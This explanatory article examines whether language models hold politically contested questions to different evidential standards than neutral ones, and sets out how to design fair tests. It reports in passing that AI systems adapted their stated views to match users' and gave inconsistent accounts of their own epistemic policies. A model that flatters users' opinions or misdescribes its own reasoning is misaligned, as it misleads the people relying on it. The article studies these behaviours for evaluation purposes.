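# Whether language models use different evidential standards on contested questions

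## Evidential standards and contested questions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer many questions that people once took to a search engine or a reference book. Some of these questions divide the public along political or moral lines. On such questions, a model may require more evidence than it does elsewhere, qualify its statements more heavily, use different sources or rely more on official bodies. It may also treat only one side of a dispute this way. Researchers in computer science, political science and philosophy have begun to test whether models behave in these ways and to debate when they should.

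Two policy questions illustrate the problem: whether raising the minimum wage reduces the number of jobs, and whether daylight saving time reduces electricity use. Economists have studied both for decades and still disagree. In both cases the typical effect is small and the estimates fall on either side of zero. For the minimum wage, Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, collected 88 studies and scaled each estimate of job losses by the accompanying pay rise. The median of the 72 studies published in journals was −0.13, which means that a minimum wage that raises a group's average pay by 10 per cent reduces the group's employment by about 1.3 per cent. Among the 21 published studies of low-wage workers in general, rather than only teenagers or restaurant staff, the median was 0.02, or practically zero. For daylight saving time, Havranek, Herman and Irsova (2016), in *Does Daylight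 Saving Save Energy?*, gathered 162 estimates from 44 studies and found an average electricity saving of 0.34 per cent on the days when the policy applies. Some estimates show increased consumption instead, and the result varies with the method and with a country's distance from the equator.

Public opinion divides by party on some contested questions but not on others. In Napolitan News Service's *Voters Disagree on Whether Minimum Wage Hike Reduces Jobs* (2026), a survey of 1,000 registered US voters, Republicans said by 61 to 23 per cent that raising the minimum wage reduces jobs, and Democrats said by 44 to 26 per cent that it does not. AP-NORC's *Few people support the daylight saving time system* (2025) describes daylight saving time as "a rare, non-partisan issue" and reports that half of Democrats and half of Republicans oppose changing the clocks twice a year.

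Suppose a model answered the two questions as follows. Both answers are fictional, but each row shows a place where real answers could differ.

| Part of the answer | Does daylight saving time save electricity? | Does a minimum wage rise cut jobs? |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | A study that pools the earlier research | One think tank from each side |
| Weight given to evidence | A contrary study is one estimate among many | A contrary study shows that nobody knows |
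| Appeal to authority | None; the answer gives the figures | "Most economists believe", with no figures |
| Hedges | One, about differences between countries | One in nearly every sentence |
| Stated confidence | 80 per cent that there is a small saving | 50 per cent that there is a small loss |

A hedge is wording that weakens or qualifies a claim, such as "may" or "some experts argue". Stated confidence is easier to check than hedging, at least over many answers, because researchers can compare it with how often the answers are correct. A model is calibrated when the two match, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Pairing one think tank with another can create false balance, which means presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as equally credible.

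The answer about jobs is harder to defend when compared with the answer about electricity, though it might seem prudent on its own. The two questions form a rough matched pair, meaning two test items made as alike as possible except for the feature under test. The match is rough because the details of the two disputes differ. For instance, *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2026) re-examined the statistical designs behind recent findings of little or no job loss. If a model had access to that paper, some extra caution about wages might be justified.

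### What a standard is, and what makes a question contested

An evidential standard is how much evidence, and what kind, a model requires before it accepts, asserts or rejects a claim. Developers do not keep this standard as a setting that anyone could look up. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, writes of implicit, uninspected "epistemic policies", and a model's own account of its policies is unreliable. In Loi's audit, the same model wrote at the end of one conversation that the strength of an argument should not depend on who makes it, and at the end of another that it is important to consider the source. Researchers therefore infer the standard from outputs by changing one feature of a question and seeing what changes in the answer.

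A contested question is one on which large, organised groups disagree for political or moral reasons, whatever the state of the evidence. A neutral question divides no such groups, though it may be hard or unsettled. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which contains instructions for an automated audit of language models, lists the cause of the Bronze Age collapse among its contested topics. Under this definition the question is neutral, because historians dispute it but no party or movement has a stake in the answer. Conversely, whether humans evolved from earlier species is still contested in some countries, though biologists settled the question long ago.

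Contested questions may be factual, moral or mixed. Whether raising the minimum wage cuts jobs is a factual question, because enough good evidence could settle it even if the political dispute continued. Whether abortion is wrong is a moral question. Facts about pregnancy bear on some of the arguments, but no measurement could settle it. On moral questions, a model can be even or uneven in the reasons it demands from each side. For example, it might expect one side to answer every objection but accept the other side's principle without defence.

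The question of whether gun laws should be stricter mixes facts and values. In a survey on gun control in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) asked people for both a prediction (whether the United States would be safer if more citizens carried concealed weapons) and a priority (whether it matters more to protect gun rights or to regulate ownership). Evidence can shift one answer without shifting the other. In their separate experiment on the death penalty, each report that executions deter crime raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale among people with moderate initial views. These people's support for the death penalty rose by only 0.06 of a point, too little to distinguish from no change. A model that hedges on "Should gun laws be stricter?" may be hedging about the facts, the values or both, and only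 hedging about the facts bears directly on its evidential standard.

### Difference by topic and difference by side

A language model can apply a double standard on contested questions in two ways. It can treat contested questions differently from neutral ones (a difference by topic), or it can treat the opposing sides of a contested question differently (a difference by side). A model can show either difference without the other.

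A model might hedge 20 per cent of its claims on neutral questions and 60 per cent of its claims on contested ones, whether the claims please the left or the right. Its hedging would differ greatly by topic but not by side. A second model might hedge 40 per cent of its neutral claims, 20 per cent of the claims that please the left and 60 per cent of those that please the right. If the two sides supplied equal numbers of claims, the second model would hedge 40 per cent of its contested claims overall, the same as its neutral rate. A researcher who compared only the averages would miss that it hedges claims that please the right three times as often as claims that please the left.

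Existing tests tend to look for a difference in standards either between topics or between political sides, but not both. The audit instructions in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* compare topics. Many other studies use a language model to score answers, but here a fixed program counts the hedges in a model's answers on disputed and settled topics. A well-calibrated model is assumed to hedge on at least 67 per cent of the disputed ones. Some of the disputed topics have thin evidence, so more hedging on them than on settled topics would not show that politics played a part. *Polistemics* (2026) compares a model's treatment of different political parties, then replaces their names with labels such as "Party A" to test whether any difference depends on the names or the evidence. A comparison among parties would miss a model that held them all to the same standard,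 but a stricter one than it applies to bridge design.

### How a model produces an answer

The evidential standard a model applies in an answer can come from several stages of its training and use. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in very large collections of text, and it may pick up the writers' habits, including any habit of writing more guardedly about politics. Further training, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves in conversation, often by rewarding answers that human raters or other models prefer. If raters prefer caution on sensitive subjects, the model will learn to be cautious there. When someone uses the model, the company running the service usually places a set of standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, and these may include a rule about political topics. Many services also let the model search the web, so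 the search engine's ranking and the model's choice of results affect what evidence it weighs.

Post-training can change how models respond to political questions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave three models survey questions on policy before and after post-training. In the 2022 version of the survey, post-training moved the models between 1.0 and 3.4 points towards the Democratic end of a scale on which the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican are about seven points apart. This shows that the positions the models expressed changed, but not whether their handling of evidence changed too.

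### Motivated reasoning in people

The best-known experiment on double standards in human judgement is reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers recruited 24 Stanford students who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion. For each study, the students saw the result first, then the method and some criticisms of it, and they rated how well the study was done on a scale from −8 to 8.

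Students who supported the death penalty rated the study that favoured deterrence 1.5 on average and the opposing study −1.6. Students who opposed it rated the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3. Both groups raised respectable objections, such as a small sample or a missing control, but mainly against the study whose conclusion they disliked, which is a difference by side in the terms used above.

The students also reported that the mixed evidence had made them more extreme, but this second result has held up less well. When Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment with 118 people online, participants' ratings of the two studies and their reports of growing more extreme both split much as they had in 1979. But Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned other people to read different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence, a comparison missing from the original experiment, and both camps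 moved towards whatever evidence they read. Benoît and Dubra (2016) also argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people who weigh mixed evidence without bias can still end up further apart. People can rate a study poorly and still learn from it, so a test of a model needs to measure both how it rates a study and how far the study shifts its conclusion.

The wider pattern is usually called motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence so as to reach a preferred conclusion. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished two goals that a person may bring to a problem. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and tend to think harder and use better methods. Those with a directional goal want a particular answer and search their memory for beliefs and rules that support it. Kunda added that they still need a justification that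 would persuade a dispassionate observer, and often give up the conclusion they wanted when they cannot build one.

Kunda also considered another explanation of the death penalty experiment. The students may have found one of the studies less plausible only because of their priors, the probabilities they gave to claims before considering the new evidence, and not because of what they wished to be true. To distinguish between the two explanations, Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Heavy and light drinkers did not differ in this way among men, who presumably held similar prior beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear.

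Such experiments don't carry over neatly to language models, because Kunda defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of the reasoning, and nobody has shown that a model has one. Saying that a model's answers show motivated reasoning describes a pattern in its outputs, in which it accepts a method when the conclusion points one way and faults the same method when the conclusion points the other way. Loi likewise uses words such as "belief" to describe responses, without any commitment about mental states.

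If language models apply a double standard to contested questions, it may differ from the one people apply. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models, mostly small or older ones, the materials from four political experiments, including the cues that had pushed human subjects towards their party's position. No model's answers closely matched the human results. The highest correlation was 0.53, where 1 would mean that the model ranked the experimental conditions exactly as the human subjects had. Several models gave too few usable answers for a comparison.

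### Why a political-leaning score does not settle the question

Much of the public argument about bias in language models is about whether they lean left or right. Aldahoul and colleagues measured the ideology of 43 models, by which they mean a stable pattern of expressed positions. They asked the models to vote on bills before Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions, and placed them on the same scales as legislators, judges and voters. The results depended partly on the comparison group. Most models looked moderate beside members of Congress, but every model they compared with voters fell on the Democratic side of the scale. A moderate overall score can also hide strong positions that cancel out. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion and strongly conservative ones on policing.

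The survey prompt asked each model to support or oppose a policy in a single word. A one-word answer contains no sources, hedges or weighing of studies, so the score records a model's position but not how the model reached it. For example, a model that favours a higher minimum wage might report the median estimate of −0.13, mention the studies that find larger losses, judge all of them by their design, and still favour the increase because it gives more weight to pay than to the number of entry-level jobs. Voters in the Napolitan News Service survey split 44 to 43 per cent on that choice. This model would have a political view but treat the evidence evenly. Another model might score in the exact centre of the scale because it accepts weak studies that favour the left on one issue and the right on the next. A leaning score would flag only the first model. Because the questions behind such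 scores are political by design, there are also no neutral questions to compare them with when measuring a difference by topic.

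## Which differences in treatment are justified

A model can respond differently to two studies without applying a double standard. One study may be better designed, or one may support a claim that was much less likely to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, accounts for these two reasons separately.

### Priors and the weight of evidence

As Hahn and Harris (2014) explain in a review of research on bias, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, then divides by the probability of seeing that evidence at all. Applying the rule to a claim and to its denial, and dividing one result by the other, gives a shorter form:

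posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80 per cent corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. "Posterior" means after the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, if a type of study reports job losses 80 per cent of the time when they are real and 20 per cent of the time when they are not, a report of job losses has a likelihood ratio of 4.

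| Prior | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 4 | 4 to 19 | about 17% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

A study with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the probability of a claim from 50 to 80 per cent, but it raises the probability of a claim that started at 5 per cent only to about 17 per cent. A model that reaches these two figures has given the evidence the same weight both times, so the difference between them is justified if the priors were justified.

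A model applies a double standard if it gives a study design a likelihood ratio of 4 when the result supports the side its answers usually favour, but 1.5 when the result supports the other side. Starting from 50 per cent, the first result would raise its confidence in the favoured side to 80 per cent, while the second would raise its confidence in the other side to only 60. If the model instead read two independent studies of equal quality, one for each side, equal weights would leave it at 50 per cent, but these weights would take it to 73 per cent confidence in the favoured side. After three such pairs, it would reach 95 per cent.

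However, unequal ratios for a single design can be justified. Suppose a study reports an effect 80 per cent of the time when the effect exists and 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't. A positive result then has a ratio of 16 in favour of the effect (80 divided by 5), while a negative result has a ratio of only 4.75 against it (95 divided by 20). Positive results from this design deserve more weight than negative ones, whichever side they support, so a fair test compares positive results with positive results.

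### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

People who fault a study because they dislike its conclusion can often reasonably reply that the conclusion conflicts with what they already know. In discussing their death penalty experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper saw nothing wrong with rating a study as better because it fits a well-founded expectation. They criticised the students only to the extent that their initial convictions were stronger than their evidence justified. Koehler (1993) found that scientists also rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with their prior beliefs, and argued that Bayesian reasoning could justify some of this.

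The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, objects that discounting evidence because it conflicts with a belief makes the conclusion depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. In the figures above, someone with no initial opinion gives a ratio of 4 to a study finding that the death penalty deters murder, then only 1.5 to an equally good study finding that it doesn't, and ends up 73 per cent confident that it does. If the studies had arrived in the opposite order, that confidence would have been 27 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, the reader has used the prior twice, once as the starting point and again to shrink the likelihood ratio.

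Kelly nevertheless defends looking harder at unwelcome evidence, which *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) calls "selective scrutiny". In Kelly's example, Cebes, a companion of Socrates, hears an argument that the soul is immortal and doesn't believe it. If Cebes rejects the argument simply because he thinks its conclusion is false, he is being dogmatic. But he might instead suspect a flaw, search for it and find a real equivocation. His disbelief led him to search, but he rejects the argument because of the equivocation, which would be an equally good reason for someone who believed in immortality.

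The same goes for rival explanations. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a believer in deterrence may accept that deterrence explains the gap, while a doubter looks for another explanation. A doubter who finds a plausible one has good reason to give the statistic less weight. Scientists behave similarly when they spend more effort on results their accepted theory cannot explain than on results it can.

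Kelly accepts that this defence has a limit. Someone who searches for flaws on only one side ends up with a skewed sample of flaws, and anyone who knows they do this should become less confident in the beliefs it favours. Kelly also treats the decision to search unevenly as a practical one, because time spent on one argument can't be spent on something else. That excuse is weaker for a language model, since running the same check on a study with a welcome conclusion usually takes little time.

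Hahn and Harris offer another defence, based on trust. A surprising report can reasonably lower a reader's trust in its source, so people with different priors can reasonably differ in how much they trust the same source. Suppose two readers each see a 50 per cent chance that a research institute is always right and a 50 per cent chance that its findings are no better than coin tosses. The institute then reports something that one reader had thought 5 per cent likely and the other 95 per cent likely. The report has a likelihood ratio of 3 for both, but the sceptical reader's trust in the institute falls from 50 to 9 per cent, while the other reader's rises to 66 per cent. When the institute next publishes on an unrelated question, its report has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for the sceptic and 4.8 for the other reader.

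Both the sceptic and the reader who trusts the institute have followed Bayes' rule. Hahn and Harris describe a simulation in which most of a population of Bayesian agents converged on the truth, but some came to believe a falsehood and distrust everyone who disagreed. The sceptic, however, discounts everything the institute publishes, including welcome results. This argument therefore doesn't justify a model that discounts an institute's findings only when they favour one side.

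### Bayesian or biased?

Researchers still have difficulty telling priors from desires, a problem Kunda tried to overcome with the caffeine experiment. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, call it an observational equivalence problem, because people tend to want their existing beliefs to be true. Because of this problem, Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, suggest that the case for motivated reasoning about climate change is less clear than many researchers have assumed.

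One solution is to measure the priors. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, had 501 US adults rate how likely 16 political statements were to be true. Half the statements favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. After each rating, participants saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", knowing that this signal was right two times in three. That gave the signal a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who began at 20 per cent and saw "TRUE" should have moved to 33 per cent. Across this study and a second one, people who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the Bayesian answer, and there was little sign that they deviated from it more in their own party's favour. The first study told participants how reliable the signal was, however, whereas disputes over real research are often about how reliable a study is.

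In four studies with 4,010 participants, *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) directly tested how people judge the quality of research. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then rated the methods of a fictitious study, which some participants did without knowing its result. Both their beliefs about whether the policy worked and their preferences contributed to biased ratings.

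Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, found that people doubted good evidence against their preferred beliefs and accepted anecdotes, or one non-expert's opinion, as evidence when these supported those beliefs. The Bayesian defence explains the second tendency poorly. A strong prior might explain why someone checks a study twice when it contradicts their belief, but it doesn't turn an anecdote into good evidence. Tests of language models should therefore include weak evidence for each side as well as strong evidence against it.

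Applying Bayes' rule correctly doesn't fix a badly formed prior. As Hutmacher and colleagues point out, weighing new evidence against old is reasonable only if the person gathered the old evidence reasonably. Defending a judgement by its prior is circular when the prior is strong because of the same discounting it is supposed to justify. For example, if the model that reached 95 per cent after three balanced pairs of studies then dismissed a seventh study because its finding was "very unlikely given the existing research", it would be treating its own earlier double standard as evidence.

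Using a prior to discount a new study isn't circular if the prior rests on evidence that the model weighed evenly, or if the objection to the study would apply whatever the study had found. A strong enough prior can sometimes justify rejecting a conclusion without a specific objection. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that motion is impossible, and Kelly thinks his contemporaries could reasonably reject his arguments before anyone could say what was wrong with them, because they had overwhelming independent evidence that things move. Few claims at the centre of a political dispute have support of that kind.

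### When mistakes are costly

A model may also hold back from asserting a claim because a mistake would do serious harm. Philosophers call the underlying argument the argument from inductive risk. Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, cite Rudner (1953) and Douglas (2009) for it, and it has four premises:

1. The evidence for a scientific claim is almost never conclusive, so anyone who accepts or rejects the claim may be wrong.
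2. Accepting a claim therefore involves judging that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to accept the claim if it is false, and to reject it if it is true.
4. Comparing those harms requires moral or practical values, which the evidence does not supply.

Values play a part in deciding what to accept. For example, Rudner observed that a manufacturer should be more certain that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

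In the simplest case, a model should assert a claim when the odds that it is true exceed the harm of wrongly asserting it divided by the harm of wrongly withholding it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, any probability above 50 per cent is enough. If a false assertion would be nine times worse, the odds must exceed 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90 per cent. A model would therefore be justified in asserting a claim that is 80 per cent likely on a trivial subject but withholding an equally likely claim on a dangerous one.

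The argument supports changing only the threshold. The claim is still 80 per cent likely to be true on both subjects, and a model that reported 60 per cent on the dangerous one to be careful would be misstating the evidence. Douglas similarly holds that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough but are not themselves reasons to think a claim true or false. Many people don't follow this distinction in their own thinking. Jettinghoff found that they approve of letting moral goals, in particular, guide their reasoning about facts.

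Separating the threshold from the weight is harder in practice, because researchers also make decisions before they have a final result. A pathologist who must decide whether an ambiguous slide shows a tumour has to choose which mistake to risk, and that choice affects the data. Values can therefore influence the evidence through many small thresholds. Researchers can guard against this by stating the rule for ambiguous cases in advance and applying it whichever way the results are going.

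Inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim, can justify different evidential standards for different topics, but only if the standards are stricter where errors would do more harm. Wrong advice about the dose of a common painkiller could be dangerous even though the subject is uncontroversial, while many contested claims about history would harm nobody directly if they were wrong. A model that is more cautious about those historical claims than about the dose is responding to controversy instead of risk.

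On a contested question, the sides often disagree about which mistake is worse. Wrongly saying that a higher minimum wage doesn't reduce employment could lead to a policy that puts people out of work, while wrongly saying that it does could deny people a pay rise. A model that is set up to avoid only one of these errors will require more evidence from one side, and that difference needs a justification that doesn't just repeat the other side's priorities.

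### Hedging claims that rest on disputed standards

If asserting a claim requires a value judgement, a speaker could try to avoid the judgement by hedging. Ward and Creel attribute this idea to the philosopher Gregor Betz. He argues that scientists can qualify a claim until it is practically as certain as "coal burns", and leave the value judgements to elected officials. Ward and Creel reply that a claim hedged that far is rarely useful. A forecast that surface temperatures will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century is very likely to be true, but no government could plan with it.

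Ward and Creel propose a different reason to hedge, drawn from the political theory of public justification. On this theory, a government may coerce people only for reasons it can justify to all of them. Ward and Creel take this to mean that a scientific claim can support policy only if shared standards of evaluation would justify it. These are the standards people would share if they had basic information and thought it through, rather than the ones they hold today. If a claim depends on a standard that reasonable people reject, hedging the claim can remove that dependence.

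The main example is a drug that slows Parkinson's disease in rodents. Some researchers are willing to infer that it will slow the disease in humans, but others insist on knowing how the drug works or seeing a larger effect. The claim "The drug slows the progression of Parkinson's disease" therefore rests on disputed standards. Researchers can avoid relying on those standards by saying "The drug slows the disease in a rodent model by 4–6 weeks" or by beginning the claim with "Assuming that human patients respond similarly to rats".

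The same argument applies to the minimum wage. Whether "raising the minimum wage destroys jobs" is true depends partly on how large a loss has to be before it counts, which people can reasonably dispute. A model can avoid that dispute by reporting Dube and Zipperer's median estimate. Adding "some experts disagree" weakens the claim without telling the reader what the disagreement is about.

Ward and Creel acknowledge that a hedge can make a claim too complicated for non-experts to follow, and that it may only postpone the value judgement, since someone eventually has to decide whether to approve the drug. They regard shared standards as a reason to hedge, but one that other considerations can outweigh. They are also writing about scientists whose claims may influence policy, and a chatbot's reply to one person is not obviously public justification in their sense. But they stress that scientific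 claims also reach the public by informal routes, and chatbots are now one of these.

The argument does not justify hedging a claim merely because it is politically contested. One of their examples is a dispute about global temperatures over the last six thousand years. Some climate scientists trust only physical traces of past temperatures, while others correct those traces with models of the oceans and atmosphere. This question calls for a hedge because the scientists disagree about the standard of evidence, even though no political movement depends on the answer. Human evolution is politically contested in some places, but it needs no hedge because it is overwhelmingly supported by standards that biologists and non-biologists can share.

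### Expert consensus and false balance

A simpler policy would be to state plainly whatever experts agree on and hedge everything else. Ward and Creel reject the equivalent rule for public debate because consensus is neither necessary nor sufficient. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists had not agreed on whether masks and school closures worked, but governments still had to act on the available evidence. The tobacco industry paid researchers to cast doubt on the link between smoking and lung cancer, which delayed agreement on a true claim. Agreement can also come too early, for instance when companies fund most of the research on their own drug.

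Consensus is better treated as evidence whose strength depends on how the consensus formed. If many research groups reach the same conclusion using different data, their agreement is hard to explain unless the conclusion is true. Agreement among groups that all rely on one dataset adds little evidence beyond the dataset itself.

This also helps settle when giving both sides becomes false balance. The reason to present a minority view is that experts are sometimes wrong, and readers can't notice this if they never see the objections. But readers take the space given to a view as a measure of the evidence for it, so equal space can mislead them. If nineteen of twenty comparable studies point one way, an answer that cites one from each side suggests even odds. A model can avoid this by explaining the minority view and the reasons for it, and saying how little evidence supports it. How strongly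 the public is divided should not change what the model says about the strength of the evidence, though it may be a reason to explain the evidence more fully.

### Moral questions

Likelihood ratios are little help with purely moral questions. To assign one to an argument against abortion, someone would have to estimate how likely the argument would be to seem convincing if abortion were permissible. Nobody has an independent record of moral truths to check that estimate against. Hahn and Harris make a related point about a review of 67 experiments on how people choose information. They note that the review pooled studies of factual beliefs with studies of attitudes, for which there may be no objective standard of accuracy.

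Philosophers sometimes speak of evidence for moral claims. In the method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, judgements about particular cases count for or against general principles, and people adjust both until they fit together. For example, the conviction that it is wrong to punish an innocent person to calm a mob counts against any principle that would allow it. But opposing sides often begin with different convictions, and philosophers disagree about whether such convictions are a guide to any moral truth.

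A model can treat like cases alike. Suppose it accepts "people have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies" as a sufficient reason when a user defends abortion, but asks for further argument when a user gives the same reason for refusing a vaccine. This difference may be justified, for example because infectious diseases spread to other people. But opponents of abortion will say that abortion also affects another being, so the model would need to examine that claim too.

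No two cases are exactly alike, so a model can always cite some difference to justify treating them differently. One way to check whether the difference explains the treatment is to apply it to a third case, where it helps the other side. If harm to others is a reason to limit bodily freedom in arguments about vaccines, it should also carry weight in arguments about drinking during pregnancy. If the model drops the principle there, the principle probably wasn't the basis for its answer on vaccines. This kind of even-handedness doesn't require a model to rate both sides' arguments as equally strong.

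### A checklist and a hard case

The following questions help to decide whether a difference in treatment is a double standard:

1. Is the claim factual, moral or a mixture, and which part is the model treating differently?
2. Does the difference come from the prior or from the weight given to the evidence?
3. If it comes from the prior, does the prior rest on evidence that the model weighed evenly?
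4. If it comes from the weight, can the model name a specific flaw, and has it looked for the same flaw on the other side?
5. If the model declines to assert a claim, would it apply the same threshold to any other claim with equal stakes?
6. Does each hedge identify an uncertainty or a disputed standard?

Suppose a model puts the probability that the death penalty deters murder at 30 per cent. It is then given two studies that compare neighbouring states. One finds fewer murders in the states with the death penalty and the other finds more. The model discounts the first study because the states may differ in their policing, and assigns it a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for deterrence. It does not discount the second, and assigns it a likelihood ratio of 4 against deterrence. The probability falls to 14 per cent.

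Deterrence is a factual question, even though abolition is partly a moral one, so Bayes' rule applies. The prior of 30 per cent may be reasonable if it rests on earlier research that the model judged fairly. The objection about policing is also reasonable, but if both studies ignore policing, it applies equally to both, and lowering both ratios to 1.5 would leave the model at 30 per cent. In that case, the fall to 14 per cent results from a double standard, even though every criticism the model made was correct.

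If the second study did take policing into account, the model would be right to give it more weight, even if it noticed the first study's weakness only because the result was unwelcome. It should still check the second study just as thoroughly, since that study may have some other fault, such as covering too few years.

The model must also decide whether to assert that the death penalty does not deter murder. Asserting this wrongly could lead to more murders, while wrongly asserting that it does deter could help to justify executions that save nobody. People disagree about how to weigh these errors, so the model would do better to report its probability, and its assumption that the neighbouring states are otherwise alike, than to choose a threshold without saying so.

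## Building a fair comparison

The double standard in the death penalty example was easy to see because the two studies shared a design. Questions about wages, vaccines or history have much less in common, so a researcher has to make them comparable before comparing a model's answers. Mistakes in running, scoring or analysing the test can still make the comparison unfair.

### Choosing and matching the questions

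A written rule for what counts as contested stops researchers from picking only the disputes where they already expect problems. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes such a rule, which a language model applies to topics from Wikipedia. A topic qualifies if people hold strong opposing views on it and those views divide clearly into left and right in US or Western politics. The rule excludes dinosaur extinction, programming languages and the best pizza topping. It also excludes regional conflicts with no clear American left and right, which would rule out Catalan independence even though large organised groups disagree about it.

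A politically neutral topic can still make a poor control question. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested six AI systems on abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control, pineapple on pizza. Every system adapted its view on pizza to the user's, so any system that didn't do so on abortion was following a policy rather than lacking the ability to agree with users. The control worked for that purpose, but it would not work in a test of evidential standards, because there is no body of evidence about pizza toppings to weigh.

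The model being tested also shouldn't supply the neutral questions, because if it leans one way, the questions it produces as neutral may be slanted too. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an early critique of a study of OpenAI's models, faults the researchers for using neutral questions supplied by the model they were testing.

Researchers then need to match the two sets of questions on every other property that could justify a different answer. Four of these properties matter most.

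| Property | A possible measure | Risk if the sets differ |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | How often the model gets basic facts about the subject right | Ignorance looks like political caution |
| Strength of evidence | Number, design and spread of the existing studies | A proper response to thin evidence looks like a double standard |
| Expert agreement | Surveys of researchers in the field | An accurate report of a dispute looks like evasion |
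| Stakes | Harm to someone who acts on a wrong answer | Ordinary care looks like political caution |

Questions about the minimum wage and daylight saving time match fairly well on strength of evidence but less well on stakes, because losing a job is worse than paying a slightly higher electricity bill. A closer match for the minimum wage might be whether routine prostate cancer screening saves lives, which doctors dispute but political parties do not.

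An invented example shows how much matching can change a result. A model hedges on 60 per cent of contested questions and 20 per cent of neutral ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. A researcher then finds that experts disagree about 80 per cent of the contested questions but only 20 per cent of the neutral ones, and calculates separate hedging rates for the questions experts disagree about and those they agree about.

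| Invented hedging rates | Contested | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which experts disagree | 70% | 60% |
| Questions on which experts agree | 20% | 10% |
| All questions as first collected | 60% | 20% |
| Matched sets, with experts disagreeing on half of each | 45% | 35% |

The model hedges far more when experts disagree, whether or not the question is political. In the matched sets, the gap falls from 40 points to 10, so the other 30 points came from the mix of questions.

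Matching can also remove too much of the gap. Some expert disagreement is a product of the controversy, like the doubts about smoking that the tobacco industry funded, and a researcher who matched on it would treat it as a neutral fact about the evidence. It is safer to report the gap before and after matching, along with the reasons for matching on each property.

### Changing one feature at a time

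Two different questions will never match perfectly, so researchers can instead write two versions of the same item and change one feature. They can reverse a study's result and keep its method, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did. They can turn a claim about one party or country into a claim about its rival. They can also hide or change the source, and some studies pair every source with every text to separate the effects of the two.

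A reversed result may be less plausible than the original, which brings back the problem of priors. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the model, in separate conversations, how likely the claim is and how good the study's method is.

Swapping sides has a similar problem, as a large test of international conflicts shows. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law at another's expense. It then swaps the two countries' names and keeps everything else the same, including the year and the invented place names. A model judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) rated how differently the tested model had treated the two countries. It gave up to 3 points each for differences in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame, for a maximum of 15.

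Two long answers always differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues also swapped the sides in control pairs, such as France and Germany or the fictional Estrygon and Barataria. This let them check whether the difference between sides is larger when the subject is contested. All seven models they tested treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than the controls, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

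The cause of the extra unevenness is harder to establish. In 22 per cent of the contested pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries, for example by calling the described events factually wrong. Excluding the pairs in which it refused or rejected the premise lowered its score from 4.96 to 3.27. A model that treats an invasion by one country as less believable than an invasion by the other may be applying a prior, which may or may not be reasonable. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that real names carry such associations, and that using fictional countries cannot fully separate priors from a developer's safety rules.

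### Running the test

Each question needs a fresh conversation, because a model's earlier answers become part of the text it uses to predict the next one. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticises a study that put dozens of questions into a single prompt and asked the model to answer each one as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. The study reported that the model mostly agreed with Democrats. Colin Fraser, whose objections the critique describes, found that reversing the order of the parties made the model mostly agree with Republicans.

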